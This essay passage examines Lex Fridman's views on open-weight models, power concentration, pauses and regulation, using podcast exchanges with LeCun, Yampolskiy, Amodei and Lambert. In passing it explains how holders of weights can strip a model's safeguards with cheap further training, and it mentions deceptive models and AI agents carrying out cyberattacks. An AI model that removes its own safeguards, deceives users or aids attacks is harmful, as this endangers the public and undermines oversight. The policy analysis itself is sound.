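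Raschka partly agreed, but thought a good textbook is still the best way to learn mathematics from the beginning, with a chatbot to supply exercises and explanations. Fridman's hope depends on people using chatbots to learn, and many will use them to avoid learning. But if he is right about the benefit, much of it comes from chatbots that already exist, which weakens the case for taking a 10% risk on superintelligence unless superintelligence would add a much larger benefit.

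Fridman spoke more plainly about his worries over work in 2026. In 2025 he had joked to Pichai that Google's AI-made podcasts were already 5 to 10 times better than his. He said he would stop making his own if AI made great ones, though he thought people would still enjoy hearing a human struggle with ideas. He found that future exciting, even if it made people nervous. In January 2026 he said on his podcast that each lost job is "a real personal tragedy", and that arguments about economic growth and new jobs don't change this for the person who loses it.

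He pressed the point with Huang, who had said that the number of radiologists grew even after AI became superhuman at reading scans. Huang said this was because hospitals could now examine more patients, and he expected NVIDIA to employ more programmers for a similar reason. Fridman answered that people, especially office workers, were right to worry about their jobs. "I don't know what to do about that pain," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He also said that he had never had so much fun programming, and hoped AI would take over the boring parts of other people's jobs in the same way. But he is a well-known podcaster who programs because he enjoys it, and someone who needs the wages could find the same tools frightening. He suggested that worried workers ask a chatbot for a plan, which may help some of them compete for the remaining jobs but won't create more.

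He is more hopeful about meaning. He hopes that "AI slop", the low-quality material that machines produce in large quantities, will lead people to value being together in person more. He told Huang that the backlash against slop in video games helps people see that they want imperfection. In 2021 he had wanted engineers to build flaws into robots so that people could love them, but in 2026 he was talking more about people's own flaws.

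## Open models, concentrated power and regulation

Fridman has said plainly that he wants AI to be widely available, a view shaped by his greater trust in ordinary people than in companies or governments. But he has mostly asked other people what they think about pausing AI development and about particular laws.

### Open weights and open source

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who has them can run the model offline on their own computer, if it is powerful enough. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, and a license sets out what they may do with them. Lambert, then at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, explained the term this way in February 2025 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*.

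People can read and change the source code of open-source software, but reading a model's weights, which Lambert called "very big matrices of numbers", tells them very little. His institute calls a model open source only if its makers publish its training data and code along with the weights. Without the data, other researchers would have to spend far more to reproduce the model.

They were discussing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. R1's license allowed any use, including commercial products, while the license for Meta's Llama models prohibited some uses. Fridman noted that DeepSeek hadn't released its code and probably hadn't released its data, but said that in terms of the open source movement "these are the good guys", meaning that they were good at sharing. Later in the episode, Lambert said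 that DeepSeek's V3 model scored about as well overall as his own team's model, except on a test of whether models say harmful things.

A year earlier, Fridman had called Llama open source without qualification, as many people do, so his praise for open source usually covers open-weight models too.

### His case for openness

Fridman made his clearest statement on open models in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said he trusts in people's basic goodness, and that AI "just empowers the goodness in humans" if it makes them smarter, especially when it is open source. He also called himself "a huge fan" of Meta's approach and thanked LeCun for making models available to people. Some of this was courtesy to a guest, but he opened the episode with the remark about goodness, and eleven months later he told Lambert that AI should be "as accessible as possible,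 as open as possible". He has supported openness in his own voice to two guests, so it is safe to count as his view.

LeCun's own argument was mainly about power. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he doesn't want a few companies on the US West Coast to control those assistants. He said no assistant can seem unbiased to everyone, so people need a variety of them, as they do with newspapers. Few organizations can afford to train a large model from scratch, but many can adapt one that another organization has released. He mentioned a project in India to adapt Llama 2 to all 22 of the country's official languages.

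Fridman called this a "beautiful vision" but said it could "potentially divide us even more" if left-wing and right-wing voters each choose a model that suits them. He was willing to accept that risk and let people resolve it themselves. He had taken the same position in 2021, when he said an AI companion should show flat-earth material to a happy flat-earther.

Fridman's defense of LeCun in June 2024 is weak evidence that he also thinks openness makes AI safer. But he returned to the idea later in that Lex Fridman Podcast episode, when he and Yampolskiy were discussing AI systems that lie. He said that if somewhat deceptive models were open, people could explore on a large scale how to stop the deception.

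Outside researchers can do things with downloaded weights that they can't do through a company's website, such as examining what happens inside the model. But open models don't get all the benefits of open-source software. A volunteer who finds a bug in a program can often fix it in an evening, and everyone gets the fix. Lambert, who works on open models himself, told Fridman on the Lex Fridman Podcast that improving a language model takes expertise and a lot of expensive computing, so open model development lacks this feedback loop and is still "mostly an ideological mission".

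### Why a release is hard to undo

In defending LeCun, Fridman described a plan to build in the open until something dramatic but survivable happens and "everybody wakes up". Yampolskiy objected that if models one, two and three cause no harm, people will release model four without thinking. Fridman replied that "you're not stuck doing it the way you always did."

He is right about future releases, but the bigger problem with the plan is that a new rule can't delete copies people have already downloaded. If model four turns out to be dangerous, the rule can only prevent the release of model five. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can at least switch a dangerous model off.

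A company can also learn from early use without giving the weights away. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei described how Anthropic had let its model Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. Claude still made plenty of mistakes, but Amodei thought releasing the feature while it was limited was very helpful because people could learn how to use it safely. This is close to Fridman's argument for open models, but Anthropic offered the feature through a service it controlled.

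Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further to be helpful and well behaved. DeepSeek published both the finished model and the version from before the second stage. Lambert's team did the second stage themselves on the equivalent version of Llama, which has 405 billion parameters. It took them a few runs and little computing power by industry standards, and their model beat Meta's own version on their tests. They included safety in those tests, but someone else could leave safety out. LeCun told Fridman that open systems could have guardrails that everyone agrees on, but this works only for users who choose to keep them.

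Fridman's belief in human goodness doesn't address the danger from the small minority who want to do serious harm. Amodei argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the world has been fairly safe so far because few people are both highly skilled and intent on doing something horrific. AI could give people with that intent the skill they lack. If one person in a million wants to cause mass deaths, a model with 10 million users has about ten users who do.

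LeCun answered that good people will have AI at least as powerful as the bad people's. A system that spreads propaganda would have to get past your own AI assistant, which would treat it as spam. This is plausible for propaganda and scams, where the defense can act as fast as the attack. It is much less reassuring for a pathogen, because an AI assistant can't carry out physical defenses such as vaccination.

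Fridman suggested to LeCun that the test for biological weapons was whether a language model makes building one any easier than a search engine does. LeCun said that studies increasingly showed it didn't, and that the laboratory work was the hard part anyway. Eight months later, Amodei told Fridman that models did sometimes provide information beyond what a search engine would, though not in a way that was dangerous from start to finish. He said he wouldn't be surprised if models in 2025 were good enough to help terrorists or other non-state groups. Anthropic planned to respond by preventing theft of the weights and by filtering what the model would do for users. A company that publishes its weights can't control who has them, and users can remove the filters. Fridman's test therefore supports openness only while models make building these weapons no easier than a search engine does.

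### Filtering what an open model learns

A developer could try to make an open model safer by controlling what it learns, for example by removing cyberattack material from its training data. To illustrate how much this might help, suppose a developer's old model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new one would score 90% without the filtering but scores 80% with it.

This kind of safeguard is harder to remove than a trained habit of refusing. A user can train a model to stop refusing a task it knows how to do, but if the model never learned the task, the user has to find the missing material and teach it. The model might still learn much of what it needs from elsewhere, such as ordinary programming. In this example, the new model would score 60 points higher than the old one without the filtering, and still 50 points higher with it.

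How much those 10 points matter depends on the attack. If we simplify by treating each score as the chance of succeeding at any one step, and each attempt as independent, an attacker who can try a single step twice succeeds 96% of the time with the filtered model and 99% with the unfiltered one, a small difference. For an attack with five steps that must all work the first time, the chances are 33% and 59%, so filtering would prevent many attacks. But with the old model, the chance would be only 0.2%.

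Releasing such a model would also have some of the advantages that Fridman and LeCun hope for. Outsiders could check whether the filtering worked, and a small company could use the model to look for security holes in its software without sending its code to anyone. Openness is easier to defend for hacking than for most other risks, because defenders can fix the holes they find. But fixing them takes time, and attackers would get the weights on the same day as defenders.

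### Pauses and laws

Fridman asked Yampolskiy on the Lex Fridman Podcast whether he favored pausing AI development, "whether it's for six months or completely". Yampolskiy wanted a pause to last until developers could meet conditions such as explaining a system, predicting its behavior and controlling it. If they never could, the pause would become a permanent ban. Fridman asked whether anyone could define these conditions precisely, but he didn't say whether he would support a pause if they could.

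Fridman didn't call for a halt to AI development, but he came closest in a remark about capitalism. Yampolskiy had just said that a company only has to be 1% better than its rivals to capture more of the profit, so each has a reason to take risks that are bad for everyone. Fridman answered that companies should want to build safe systems, so safety and profit needn't conflict, unless safety is so difficult that it requires halting development completely, "which is also a possibility".

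Fridman was similarly noncommittal about SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, when he asked Amodei to describe its pros and cons. Amodei said its main ideas resembled Anthropic's own policy of testing each new model for dangerous abilities and adding protections when it finds them. He wanted a law because a voluntary policy doesn't help much if three companies out of five are careful and two aren't. But he also thought a clumsy law would waste people's time and turn them against regulation for good, so he wanted a "surgical" one. Fridman's only comment was that they should "come up with something surgical, like you said".

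Fridman accepts some regulation in principle. When Yampolskiy brought up deaths from cars, Fridman said governments can use policies and incentives to reduce a technology's risks while weighing them against its benefits, and that they would do the same with AI. Yampolskiy objected that you can't weigh risks you can't predict. Fridman thought AI would develop slowly enough for people to collect the data.

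But Fridman has little faith in the lawmakers who would write the rules. He told Yampolskiy that Congress's "cluelessness" about technology was "heartbreaking, honestly". Yampolskiy agreed and said this was exactly what scared him, because everyone assumes politicians will pass the right laws once AI gets dangerous. This is one of his best points in the conversation, because a plan to build now and regulate at the first sign of danger needs lawmakers who can recognize the sign and respond quickly. Fridman can't consistently rely on lawmakers to do that while thinking they are clueless about technology.

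Amodei's version of the plan works better when lawmakers are slow. It also imposes strict rules only on dangerous models, but the trigger is a test result, with a margin for error, rather than a public scare. In June 2024 Fridman spoke of a "dramatic demonstration of capability" that could lead to a lot of damage, and a test could count as one. If that is what he meant, he and Amodei roughly agree on when to regulate, and the remaining question is whether companies should publish a model's weights before anyone has tested it.

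Some supporters of open models suspect that warnings about AI are a way to get rid of those models. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, describes a speech at the UN's Open Source Week that year in which LeCun called fears about AI overblown and suggested that the aim of raising them is probably regulation that would destroy open alternatives. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Fridman read out a joke of LeCun's that made an earlier version of this argument. In it, a pencil tycoon responds to the invention of the ballpoint pen by demanding that the government license pen makers. Fridman said that this sort of reaction seems to be part of human psychology. Even if he is right, a company can have a selfish reason to warn about a real danger. Amodei insisted to Fridman that he wasn't inventing the risks to keep competitors out, and said that Anthropic's tests showed models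 getting better at worrying tasks every few months.

### The people who would control AI

Near the end of their conversation, Fridman told Yampolskiy, "I'm more afraid of humans than AI systems." He said that most people want to do good but that everyone is capable of evil, and that AGI would test people by giving them absolute power. He imagined a small group taking control, then one person with "a mustache or a funny hat" making speeches. He had explained earlier that many of his disagreements were devil's advocacy, but he raised this fear as his own.

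This fits with Fridman's belief that people are fundamentally good, because he also thinks power corrupts them. If so, it makes sense to spread power among as many people as possible. His belief about power also makes him uneasy about people learning to control AGI, which Yampolskiy considers impossible. Somebody would then hold that control, and Fridman said that this scares him too.

Fridman found some comfort in the idea that tyrants become incompetent and lose power. Yampolskiy said AI would help them keep it, for instance through perfect surveillance. Fridman saw the point and added that the dictator might also be immortal.

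Open weights reduce this danger only partly. They stop a company from deciding what everyone's assistant may say, which was Fridman's concern in March 2024 when he told LeCun he was really worried about "AI overlords" talking down to people in corporate language. But they don't give anyone the data centers needed to train the next model. When Fridman asked how Meta could afford to give its models away, LeCun answered that Meta needed them for its own services anyway, so sharing them didn't hurt its business. So the public has open models only as long as sharing suits the companies that make them. A dictator with the largest data centers could also download everyone else's models and keep his own secret.

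Fridman told LeCun that it mattered who got nuclear weapons first, and that the world would be different if Hitler, Stalin or Mao had. The comparison is awkward for Fridman because, if AI is like nuclear weapons, it may be better for one careful group to stay ahead than for everyone to have it. LeCun said AI isn't like that, because progress is gradual and discoveries spread quickly. Fridman put the same argument to Yampolskiy three months later.

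### Whether his stance has changed

Fridman's support for openness hardly changed between March 2024, when he said that open AI empowers human goodness, and February 2025, when he wanted AI to be "as open as possible". By 2025 he was more precise, distinguishing weights from code and data.

Fridman has consistently worried about concentrated power since at least 2021, when he said on Huberman's podcast that he didn't want any central authority deciding what people see. In June 2024 he said he feared what people would do with absolute power. That November he told Amodei that AI increases the amount of power in the world and can do "immeasurable damage" if people concentrate and abuse it. Amodei had just made much the same point, but Fridman had made it earlier to a guest who was more worried about the machines.

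Fridman has also been consistent about government. Eight months after complaining about Congress, he called government "so old school" on his podcast and said that DOGE, the Trump administration's project to cut and modernize it, was exciting. He thought that bureaucracy protects centers of power and that better software would break them down. He was talking about how government works, not AI law, and he didn't mention that software can also give a government more power over its citizens.

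None of these pairs includes a statement from 2023, so they can't show whether GPT-4's release that spring changed his mind. He took no position on pauses or SB 1047 in these conversations.

Fridman's view of the danger from existing systems seems to have shifted. In June 2024 he argued for building in the open partly because he had seen no significant damage from AI, but by January 2026 he thought that even fairly simple AI could destabilize civilization. These remarks don't contradict each other, because AI could be capable of damage it hadn't yet done. But the later one makes it harder to argue that today's models are safe enough to give to everyone. AI agents have since carried out the cyberattacks that Ronacher listed in September 2026. Under the plan Fridman defended in 2024, regulation was supposed to begin at a sign of danger, and if he meant it, these attacks look like that sign.
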